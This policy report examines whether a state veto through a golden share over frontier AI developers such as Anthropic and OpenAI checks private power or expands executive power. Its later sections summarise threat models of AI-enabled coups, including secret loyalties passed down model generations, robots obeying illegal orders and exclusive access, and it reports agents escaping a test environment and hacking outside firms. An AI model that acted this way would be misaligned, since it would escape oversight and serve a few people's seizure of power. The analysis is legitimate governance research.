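# Whether a government veto over frontier AI developers checks or enables the concentration of power

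## What a state veto is and how it could apply to AI developers

A state veto is a government's legal right to forbid specified decisions of a company, such as a sale to a foreign buyer or the closing of a factory. The government need not own or run the company. It usually holds the veto through a golden share, a special share that gives its holder consent rights over listed decisions, regardless of the share's monetary value. British governments made golden shares familiar in the 1980s, when they were selling state companies and wanted to keep some control over them. The United States acquired a prominent one in the steelmaker US Steel in 2025.

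People disagree about whether governments should have such a right over frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Supporters fear that a few executives at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will control a technology on which armies, ministries and whole industries depend, with nobody outside the company able to stop them. Opponents fear that a president with a veto over those companies will end up controlling the technology instead. Much of the argument depends on technical points of company law.

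### How a company is governed

Shareholders own a company. An ordinary share carries a claim on the profits and a vote, which shareholders use mainly to elect a board of directors. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, while the executives run the business from day to day. All of them must follow the company's charter (in the US, the certificate of incorporation), which is filed with the state where the company is incorporated. The charter sets out the classes of shares and the rights of each. Changing it normally takes a board resolution and a shareholder vote.

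Voting control of a company can be separated from economic ownership. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) points out that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of its votes. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds 26% of the stock but appoints every director. Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, has planned a more extreme separation. A single "Class T" share, controlled by a trust, will carry the right to appoint a majority of the board, and a single "Class F" share, owned by a company of the founders, will carry 50.1% of the voting power. Neither share has any claim on Anthropic's economic value, yet whoever controls both effectively controls a business with a target valuation of $1.4 trillion.

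A golden share relies on the same freedom to write special rights into a charter, for a narrower purpose. The charter lists certain decisions that the company cannot take unless the holder of the share consents. According to filings quoted by Spotlight PA (2025), US Steel needs "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" for such decisions while Trump is president. Acting without that consent would breach the charter, and a court could stop the company even if every director and every other shareholder approved. Some golden shares also come with a board seat. When Trump appointed a US Steel director in November 2025, his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) cited the article of the charter that gave him the right.

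A government could obtain a golden share in an AI developer as a condition of approving a takeover, as happened when the Japanese company Nippon Steel took over US Steel. A developer could also grant one voluntarily. The European Corporate Governance Institute's briefing note *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* describes how the Australian shipbuilder Austal gave its own government information and veto rights over its defence subsidiary in 2025, plus an option to buy if control of the company changed hands. The British route, in which a government keeps one share when it sells a state company, is closed because the leading US developers were never state companies. Unless legislation compels the change, a golden share would need the agreement of the people who can amend the developer's charter. At Anthropic that would mainly mean the founders, whose one share is enough to decide any general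 vote of stockholders.

### Four instruments

A golden share differs from an equity stake, which is ordinary ownership of part of a company, with or without votes. A government can hold a large equity stake and still be unable to forbid anything. But writers on this subject often use "golden share" for any government holding. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, applies the name to a partial equity stake, and *AI*, a paper from the think tank American Action Forum, treats "direct equity stakes" and "golden shares" as the same thing.

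A golden share lets the state block only the decisions on its list. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister et al., 2025) gives a typical set: moving the headquarters, shifting production abroad, buying certain competitors and closing plants. On paper, the holder can refuse a plan but cannot write one. Review is the weak point, because the holder need not give reasons for a refusal unless the charter requires them, though the company can ask a court whether the decision was on the list. The EU's Court of Justice has been much stricter. By ECGI's count, it gave 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013, and only two arrangements passed its proportionality test. The court would accept a veto in the energy sector if it was narrow and open to effective judicial review. It also held that such rights could restrict investment even if no government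 had ever used them.

There is some evidence for that last point from Britain, where golden shares capped any one investor's votes in the regional electricity companies at 15%. Once those shares expired, buyers acquired all but one of the twelve companies within two years. A veto can evidently influence what people attempt for years even if the government never refuses anything, and without a refusal a court has little to review.

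Voting equity is ordinary shares with votes, and the power it gives depends on the size of the holding. Porcaro imagines a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. A government could buy 51% of them for $102 million and then replace the board and the executives. Through the board, it could order anything a board can order, including that a product be released or withdrawn. A minority holding does not give this control, but it may be enough to block decisions. German law, for example, gave the state of Lower Saxony a blocking minority of 20% in Volkswagen. The other shareholders are the natural check on a government's use of its shares, because they can sue directors for sacrificing the company's interests. Legislation can remove that check. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would transfer half the stock of leading AI companies to a public fund, and the American Action Forum notes that government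 directors would be immune from such suits when they pursued the fund's goals.

Passive equity gives the state a share of a company's gains but no say in its decisions, because the holder has no votes or has agreed not to use them independently. The best-known case is the US government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which made it the largest single shareholder but came without a board seat. Under company law, the state cannot use such a stake to block or order anything. It may still have influence because it also regulates the company and buys from it; The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* calls it "both shareholder and referee". Reviewing a passive stake largely means tracking the money, which Fortune (2026) found hard to do. There are no public securities filings for stakes in privately held firms such as Vulcan Elements and xLight,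 and federal budget rules treat a share purchase as money spent, with very little mechanism for recognising what comes back.

A government can use a regulatory power to block a company's actions without holding a share in the company. An official forbids a transaction, an export or a product under a law that applies to everyone in the same position, whether or not the company consents. President Joe Biden used such a power in January 2025 to prohibit the US Steel takeover that Trump later allowed, after a referral from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the panel that reviews foreign acquisitions. In principle this power only lets the state stop things, but in practice an official who can forbid a deal can also attach conditions to it. The US Steel golden share began as one of those conditions.

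The statute determines who can review a regulatory block. Many laws require reasons and allow an appeal to a court. The law on foreign takeovers puts the president's decision beyond judicial review, although courts have heard complaints about the procedure that led to it. A power can therefore be based on legislation and still be exempt from most scrutiny. The term "statutory block" is useful for a narrower kind of power, one that legislation creates to stop a release or activity, with stated grounds, procedure and review.

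Governments have sometimes treated regulation as a substitute for a golden share. France abolished its golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine when it could rely on screening foreign investment in energy instead, and Britain removed its golden shares in water and electricity companies, which regulators already oversaw. Germany and Italy had no such alternative and fought the European court over theirs for years. But those cases mostly concerned takeovers and security of supply, so regulation and golden shares may not be interchangeable for decisions about AI models.

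### Private and public concentration

In this report, power concentration means a shift of control over government, force or the economy to a few people whom others can no longer restrain or remove. A very large company has a great deal of power, but it does not meet this definition if its customers can leave, its regulators can fine it and its shareholders can dismiss its chief executive.

Private concentration means that a developer's leaders hold the concentrated power. Writing about Anthropic's quarrel with the US government in 2026, Just Security argued that a government which declines to regulate the most powerful AI labs "remains at their mercy" because it still needs them. That seems too strong for any one company. By June the Department of War had announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). A customer that can switch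 like this does not depend on a single supplier, though it may well depend on the handful it can choose among.

Public concentration is the concentration of power in the executive, meaning the head of government or state and the departments that answer to that person. The worry is that the executive, which already has power over the army, the police and public money, would also gain control over frontier AI, and that courts, legislatures and voters could then no longer restrain it.

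A single veto can reduce private concentration and increase public concentration. Suppose that a developer's founders can sell the company on their own authority, and the president then acquires a veto over any sale. The founders can no longer sell without the president's consent, though the president cannot sell the company either. If the president could do nothing more than block a sale, the veto would only be an additional check on the founders. But a president who can refuse a sale that the founders badly want can also ask for something in return for approving it, perhaps a model with fewer restrictions for the police, or public support for a policy. This ability to obtain concessions by threatening to use a right is called leverage. It increases public concentration to the extent that nobody can restrain the person who has it, so much depends on who holds the veto and who can overrule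 the holder.

The two kinds of concentration can also be the same control in different hands, because founders who gather control of a company into two shares make it easier for someone else to take. Porcaro suggests that the US government, which may take private property if it pays just compensation, could try to seize only Anthropic's two controlling shares. Since neither share has any economic value, the government might pay far less than $1.4 trillion. Porcaro thinks a seizure is unlikely to happen soon and that a court might be sceptical of it.

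### Where matters stand in December 2026

No US frontier AI developer is known to have issued a golden share to any government. Current proposals involve equity stakes instead. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, starts from two of them, the Sanders bill and an offer by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give the government a stake, which other reports put at 5%. The Sanders bill proposes voting equity and board seats, and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge it as unconstitutional. Altman's idea looks closer to passive equity, with a fund that would pay dividends to citizens. It too would probably need an act of Congress, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026).

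It is unclear how far the talks have gone. Trump said that he had discussed "partnerships" with AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, but in July the trade publication PYMNTS ran the headline *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The administration has repeatedly bought stakes in other companies, and Washington owns equity in 40, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026).

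China is further along, and its government has reportedly taken small stakes in units of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, all of which build large AI models. Hult (2025), in *With his 'golden share' in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism*, describes the Chinese version, the "special management share", as a way to give state-backed bodies authority over key decisions without full state ownership. These stakes are the nearest thing to a golden share in a major AI developer. Hult presents them as a means of overseeing the technology sector in general, so they are weak evidence of how a veto over a model's release would work. The Russian search company Yandex also has a golden share, held by a foundation that outside observers regard as a government proxy.

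Of the four instruments, the US government has so far used only the regulatory power to block on frontier developers, through the export controls that held up Anthropic's models in 2026. A statutory block designed for AI has only been proposed. The Institute for Security and Technology recounts that a White House executive order, an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules and a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act all appeared in June 2026. At the time, Altman was urging Congress to fund model testing but not to require approval of models.

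### A hypothetical company

The arguments for and against a veto are easier to compare when they concern the same company. Larkfield AI is an invented US developer with one of the world's most capable models. Its three founders own 12% of the stock and control 55% of the votes, and outside investors own most of the rest. The US government holds one golden share in Larkfield, with no dividend, no board seat and no other vote. Under the charter, the company needs the president's written consent for four decisions:

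- the sale of the company, or of a controlling stake in it;
- the relocation of its headquarters or its main operations to another country;
- any change to its charter;
- the release of a new model, meaning that people outside Larkfield can use it or download it.

The first two are conventional. The third is included because the founders have enough votes to rewrite most of the company's rules by themselves once the board agrees. The fourth has no counterpart in the US Steel list, and it does not cover internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model, whether released or not. Larkfield's staff could therefore start using a new model the day they finished training it, without asking the government.

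## The case that a veto checks private control of AI

The case for a state veto starts from the fact that a small number of unelected people control the leading AI developers. Its supporters add that competition stops those people from restraining themselves, and that a president, unlike a founder, can lose an election. The people who defend these claims want different things, and few have a golden share in mind, but together the claims form a serious argument for letting the state refuse some of a developer's decisions.

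### Who controls the developers

Anthropic's two controlling shares will give two small groups control of nearly all the important votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will choose most of the board, and the seven co-founders will decide almost everything else. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees" who help the company balance its goals. People who buy the ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote, according to a passage of the filing that Lichtenberg quotes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

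The founders' power does not depend on their wealth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2% of the company, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock and can do so without losing a say over the founders' share. In practice, four of the seven founders can settle a general vote by agreeing on how to vote that share. If no majority agrees, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The share lapses if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

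The trust's power has no end date. In October it had one empty seat and four trustees: Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The public did not elect them and cannot remove them. Together, the trustees and the founders are eleven people with formal control of Anthropic.

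The two groups can restrain each other to some extent. The directors the trust elects could dismiss Amodei. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them, and expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely.

Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which develops AI models as well as rockets and went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. The public's shares carry one vote each and the insiders' shares carry ten. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports that this gives Musk more than 80% of the votes with about 42% of the economic interest. The argument for an outside check is therefore stronger at SpaceX, where the other shareholders together could not outvote Musk, than at Anthropic, where people who are not the chief executive's allies might be able to replace the chief executive.

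The record of internal guardians gives supporters of a veto some reason to distrust them. According to Fortune's report on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, only three companies have ever given such guardians power to override investors. The arrangement failed at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and took him back within days. The third company is Anthropic. Three companies are a tiny sample, but a check is weaker if a company's own leaders or staff can undo it.

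The number of people in control matters more if AI can do the work of a large staff. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, warns of "extreme concentration of power" once "a few people operating a large computer" can do what used to take thousands of experts. An executive who needs thousands of engineers is restrained by their ability to refuse or resign. That restraint would weaken as AI replaced them. Some people fear an AI-enabled power grab for the same reason, since AI could replace the human cooperation that seizing power once required.

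### Competition between developers

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would act on its own to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. The third step was a global agreement. Altman endorsed the idea within hours and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk replied "Dario is right" (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026).

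Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, summarise the leaders' position as being that none of them can slow down alone. The developers' own words are often more careful. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, Amodei and Pachocki among them according to Fortune, signed a joint statement that described each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. A company can resist such pressure. Pachocki promised in September that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". It had already paused its model training that summer, after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety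 slowdown* (2026). But no developer can slow the others, as Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out.

Invented numbers can illustrate the prisoner's dilemma in Axios's headline. Suppose Larkfield and one rival can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Larkfield does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. The rival is in the same position, so both race and each gets 1. A government with a veto over both companies' releases could make both slow down, so that each gets 3. The companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other, which is useful because antitrust law may deter even beneficial cooperation on safety, as Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

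A veto over Larkfield alone would not help, because Larkfield would get 0 while its rival took the customers. The argument therefore supports a golden share in every leading developer. Even that would not bind Chinese companies, and US developers and officials fear losing the lead to them. The argument also assumes that slowing releases is enough, but a developer can keep training and using models internally.

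Some developers may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". A company that means this would rather slow down with the others than race ahead of them, so in the example its payoff for racing ahead would drop from 4 to below 3. It needs proof that the others have slowed, but evaluators could supply that proof without the power to stop anyone. On this premise, a veto is necessary only if at least one important developer would race ahead despite the proof.

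Critics of the industry doubt its sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Karpf adds in a newsletter that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

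Supporters of a veto can argue that somebody outside the company needs the power to stop it whether or not its leaders are sincere, because competition makes it hard for sincere leaders to slow down and insincere ones will not want to. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, an outsider to most AI developers today can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They mention the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could forbid actions but not direct them. A golden share that covered a short list of decisions would give the state a similar role in a company.

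### Accountability to voters

The democratic argument for a veto is that somebody has to hold power over frontier AI, and it should be someone voters can remove. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would go well beyond a veto by creating a 50% public stake with voting rights. The argument for voting rights, rather than dividends alone, is that the public has to live with a developer's decisions and so should help make them. Dividends might compensate people for some of the consequences, but would give them no say in whether the company released a model.

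A 50% stake would give the public less voting power than the figure suggests. At Anthropic, the ordinary shares will together carry 49.9% of the general vote, and the founders will have 50.1%. A fund that held half of the ordinary shares would have about 25% of the vote, and the trust would still choose most of the board. To give the public real control, Congress would have to override the company's charter as well as transfer the stock. A golden share avoids this problem because its consent rights do not depend on how many votes the holder has.

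Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 prompted a blunter version of the democratic argument. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson was among those who argued that no private firm should hold power that rivals the state's. On this view, elected governments, not company executives, should set the limits on what an army may do.

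A veto would not have settled that dispute, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to supply something, and a veto does not, on paper, let the government order a company to do anything. Thompson's argument supports a power to direct developers, which is more than a golden share provides. Thompson also overlooks the value of a private refusal. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own companies to resist the military's pressure. They evidently thought a company could be a check on the state, at least when the state wanted help watching its own citizens.

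### From steel to AI

The Harvard Law Review note *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* defends the US Steel golden share on its merits. It calls the share "a welcome new tool" and rejects the criticism that the share is a worrying use of government power. The note is about steel, but a supporter of a veto over AI could use the same reasons.

The government can obtain a golden share under foreign-investment review only if the business agrees. US Steel and Nippon Steel agreed, but the alternative was to lose a takeover that offered shareholders 40% more than the market price and that a president had already blocked once. An AI developer that is not selling itself to a foreign buyer does not face that choice. It might still agree because it wanted export licences or defence contracts, but then the government's other powers over it would limit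 how free its consent was.

Relying on consent is also a problem because the people who can give it on a developer's behalf are the people the veto should restrain. Larkfield's founders would be unlikely to give up any freedom they expected to need. A golden share they accepted willingly might therefore not restrain them much, and a stricter one would probably require some pressure.

The note also claims that a golden share creates "something akin to a principal-agent relationship", in which the company has certain obligations to act loyally towards the government as a stockholder. When the government uses its veto, it makes the company put the national interest before the company's own. For a steelmaker, the national interest is fairly easy to state, because it means keeping the plants open and the capacity in the country, and anyone can check whether a plant is running.

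The people in charge of AI disagree about the national interest. Amodei wants developers to slow down. Grech reports that President Trump rejected that idea in September as a gift to China and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A veto restrains developers only when its holder wants to restrain them, and a president who thinks this has little reason to veto a release. Trump's position may have softened since. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that a White House accord with developers later that month advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

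As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already balance its stockholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity. A duty of loyalty to the US government could also conflict with that purpose, because humanity includes more than the citizens of one country. The dispute over surveillance is an example of how this could happen.

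Flexibility is the argument for golden shares that applies best to AI. An ordinary foreign-investment agreement sets fixed limits on what a company can do, whereas a golden share creates what the Harvard Law Review note calls "an ongoing dialogue", in which the company can try to persuade the government not to use its veto in a particular case. This would suit AI, because nobody can be very confident that a rule written today will fit the models of 2028. A consent right over releases would let the government judge each model by what it can do.

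Yet the note also concedes that golden shares "may only rarely be the right solution". They suit acquisitions of moderate risk, because continuing government involvement may not cure the problem when the risk is too high, and the prospect of it may put the buyer off when the risk is very low. Developers describe their own technology as more than a moderate risk. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a release could lead to that, the government should have a prohibition and a test that the model has to pass, rather than negotiate case by case.

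Mistakes would also be harder to correct with AI than with steel. US Steel can restart an idle plant, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once people have downloaded them. That is a good reason for somebody to have the power to stop a release, but a poor one for leaving the decision to a conversation between a company and a president.

### Whether elections discipline the holder

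Courts would do little to restrain a president who held a veto like the one over US Steel, because foreign-investment law lets the president decide, without judicial review, what threatens national security. According to the Harvard note, the executive will also decide whether to acquire new golden shares until Congress adds safeguards, so elections would have to be the main check on the president.

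Suppose that a president refuses to let Larkfield release a model because the founder of a rival company is a large donor. To punish the president for this, voters would have to hear about the refusal, work out the reason and care about it more than prices or wars. Even hearing about it would be difficult. The law keeps the US Steel security agreement confidential, for example, so the public knows its main terms only because the companies and officials chose to disclose them. If the president's staff told Larkfield in advance that a request would fail, there would be no refusal to report. The president might also be in a second term, as Trump is, and unable to stand again. An election every four years is also a slow remedy for a technology whose developers worry about the next 6 to 12 months.

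Supporters can answer that voters have little influence over a president's use of a single veto, but none over how Anthropic's founders vote their share. Congress can hold hearings about a president's decision, and a rival candidate can promise to decide differently. This answer is much less persuasive if the president can use the veto as leverage.

Amodei has defended outside limits on developers on different grounds. According to Fortune, he wrote in August that whether regulation helps ordinary people depends on its content. In the same post, which The Code has archived, he argued that good institutions "can vest power in ideas rather than people". US Steel's charter comes close to doing the opposite, because it names Trump.

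One advantage of a named veto holder is that everybody knows whom to blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person behind every important decision about AI, but they also want a record of who challenged the decision and a public summary of what happened. A golden share provides a named holder with the power to veto, but the charter would have to require the record and the summary, beginning with a duty to publish every refusal and the reasons for it.

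## The case that a veto gives the executive too much power

Opponents of a state veto also fear that a few people could control frontier AI, but they worry more about presidents than about founders. A founder with a very capable model still faces the police, the courts and the army. A president already commands the army and directs the federal police, and mainly needs other people's cooperation to use them. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in detail how AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. They were not writing about golden shares, and they even recommend one kind of government veto, so using their work against a state veto requires further argument.

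### Why rulers need other people

A president with a veto over frontier AI developers might attempt an executive coup, in which a head of state removes the checks on the office one at a time, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. In AXRP's *46* (2025), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Davidson distinguishes this from a military coup, in which officers overthrow the government. Davidson's example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was authoritarian by 2020. Established democracies rarely suffer military coups, but they have been less resistant to executive ones.

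Rulers depend on soldiers most directly. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains that soldiers in a coup try to guess what the others will do, because nobody wants to shoot at colleagues or end up on the losing side. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the army has joined them, and if nobody contradicts the announcement, it can come true. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army might be enough for a coup. But soldiers can also refuse. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, several South Korean commanders did so during the 2024 constitutional crisis and probably averted something worse.

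A president also needs officials to carry out orders. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened. Federal employees can delay an order, misinterpret it or not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, thinks the practical difficulty of controlling nearly 3 million people has constrained presidents more than anything in the constitution.

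A government's dependence on workers is less obvious. A country cannot function unless people do their jobs, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. Governments also depend on the taxes workers pay. Those that live on oil or minerals instead tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and Forethought suggests that revenue from taxing AI companies could have the same effect.

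If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a ruler would not have to persuade any of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about dictators, who now need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. The change could be gradual. Rozenshtein gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing video, in which 20 people with AI do work that used to take 2,000. An official who needs only 20 people for a questionable task has far fewer potential objectors. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that replacing soldiers altogether would take much more capable AI and robots than existed then.

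### Three risk factors

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army rushes to buy robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state but not taught which comes first, so in some situations they follow illegal orders. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and this provides a respectable reason to ask for obedient robots.

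Existing military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to its human operators. A robot that could not take part in a coup would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insisted that an order was legal, and many people would not trust a machine with that decision. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in civilian offices. An official who refuses an illegal order has some legal protection, and one who obeys it may face prosecution under the next president. By default, neither the protection nor the threat of prosecution would affect an AI system.

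AI could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Forethought considers company leaders the most likely source. A chief executive could replace the staff with obedient AI systems and instruct them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty on until the army bought a system that had it, and no other human would need to know. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, though in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. Auditors might struggle to detect deception in later models if their own AI were weaker than the company's. *AI Integrity* (2026) also warns that executives at frontier developers may face unprecedented temptation to instil such loyalties when capabilities jump.

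Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI much more powerful than anyone else's. Forethought expects fewer leading developers as training costs rise, and fewer people with full access inside each developer as AI replaces researchers. Chief executives could demand unrestricted access because it made them more productive, and heads of state could demand it for national security. Exclusive access would make the other two dangers worse. A president could ask a superhuman AI how to get loyal systems into the army, and a chief executive could insert loyalties that nobody else could detect.

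### What presidents and chief executives could do

A president could give orders to military systems that were loyal to the presidency. Forethought also describes a president who keeps the best hacking capabilities for a small circle of officials. When the legislature resists, the president disables some of the army's AI systems and uses the others to impose martial law. Even without force, a president with exclusive access to AI that was very good at political strategy could use it to help win elections, watch opponents and find legal grounds to prosecute them, until the remaining checks were too weak to constrain the presidency.

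Rozenshtein thinks presidents could gain a great deal of this power without superhuman AI and within current constitutional law. Thousands of criminal statutes are tolerable partly because prosecutors cannot pursue every violation, and AI could enable them to. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every government memo against the president's likely wishes. In January 2025 the administration emailed federal employees an offer to resign on favourable terms, and its Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. Meta could not refuse, because it had released the model for anyone to download.

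A company leader has no lawful authority over an army and would have to find a way around this. One way is to build secret loyalties into military systems. Forethought also describes a hypothetical company that automates its research, then its factories, and becomes so dominant that the government tries to break it up. The chief executive responds by ordering the company's robots to build an army of small drones. This scenario is a good reason to want a government that can stop a company early.

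Forethought proposes safeguards against both dangers. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone give an AI secret loyalties, and government AI systems should not serve a political party. Outside auditors should check AI systems for secret loyalties, and security should be strong enough to stop even the most senior executives from tampering with them. Several independent groups should have access to powerful capabilities, or at least be able to monitor their use.

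One of these proposals, from Forethought, is that contracts between developers and governments let either side veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. Forethought adds that regulation could require approval for some of them. With a golden share, by contrast, only the state has a veto. The share also lasts beyond any one project, and the state could use it to stop a developer from sharing a model as widely as Forethought recommends. Forethought warns against putting AI development under a single authority unless other risks make that necessary.

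### How a veto could help a president

A veto over releases could help a president get exclusive access to frontier AI. Forethought claims that such access is dangerous and that a head of state may demand it on security grounds. It does not connect a golden share to a power grab, so that connection is an inference from its claims.

Suppose Larkfield AI finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in computer systems. The president, whose consent is needed for release, lets only the government use it. Larkfield must still be willing to supply the model, since the share doesn't entitle the government to it, but the government is a valuable customer and the only one Larkfield has. According to Forethought, a recent executive order already gives parts of the government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. With a veto, the president could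 extend that head start for as long as the charter allowed.

The length of the delay matters because AI keeps improving in the meantime. Suppose the public normally gets Larkfield's models three months after its staff do, and the president delays one model by another six. The public is then nine months behind. If AI has made research four times as fast, those nine months contain three years of progress at the old rate. These numbers are invented, but Forethought argues that a delay of months could become an enormous gap once AI speeds up its own development.

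If Larkfield refused to supply the government, the same veto would give Larkfield's own leaders, instead of the president, exclusive access to the model, and the public would be just as far behind. A release veto therefore reduces the number of people who can use a powerful model, regardless of who keeps access. That may be right for a model that helps people make weapons, but Forethought would rather share a model widely if it is mainly good at political strategy.

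A president with golden shares in several developers could also favour one of them. Approving its models quickly and its rivals' slowly would give it more customers and more money for its next model. A veto must cover every developer to slow a race, and that coverage would let a president choose which one wins. Forethought considers a coup significantly more likely if one project is far ahead, because several projects of similar ability could use their systems to monitor one another's.

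The third danger is that a company could lose its ability to refuse. Forethought counts terms of service among its safeguards because a government cannot rewrite them alone. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how such terms can work. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the government could have cancelled the contract and found another supplier instead of designating the company a supply chain risk. An administration that reacts to a refusal this way might well use a veto to punish one. Larkfield's founders would have to consider whether turning down a surveillance contract would lead to a veto of their next release, even if no official mentioned the possibility. They could not protect themselves by writing a ban on such contracts into the charter, because changing the charter also requires the president's consent.

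The inference is strongest for exclusive access. A veto might help a president get more obedient systems from a developer, but it would not put those systems in charge of an army. Building in a secret loyalty would require help from somebody inside the company, and the power to refuse a release does not give a president access to the training process. In the email episode, the administration needed no hold over Meta because a model that anyone could download was good enough for the job. This suggests that a veto adds to the executive's power only where the newest models can do something important that freely available ones cannot.

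### The liberal objection

Some opponents of state control see dangers in it short of a coup. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues that government partnerships with AI companies and stakes in them would make decisions about model design, access to information and acceptable answers political. "Control points will multiply," he writes, and officials would find it easier to penalise groups and ideas they disliked. His argument treats AI as an information technology as well as an industrial one. People ask models about wars, candidates and laws, so an official who can influence the answers can influence what the public knows.

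Thierer's best evidence comes from broadcasting. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and a late-night host's jokes about Trump, and has boasted of "wins" over the media. A president with a veto over model releases could apply similar pressure, holding up Larkfield's new model on security grounds while making it known that the previous one had been unfair to the administration. Thierer adds that the government has already used its US Steel share to keep a plant open, and he sees no reason it wouldn't apply the same pressure to content.

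The broadcasting example also weakens Thierer's case against golden shares in particular, because Carr's power comes from legislation. If a statutory regulator can threaten companies over speech, abolishing golden shares would not remove the problem. Thierer prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone. The important difference is then between general rules, which a company can read in advance, and permissions that an official gives or withholds case by case. Golden shares and many licences fall into the second group.

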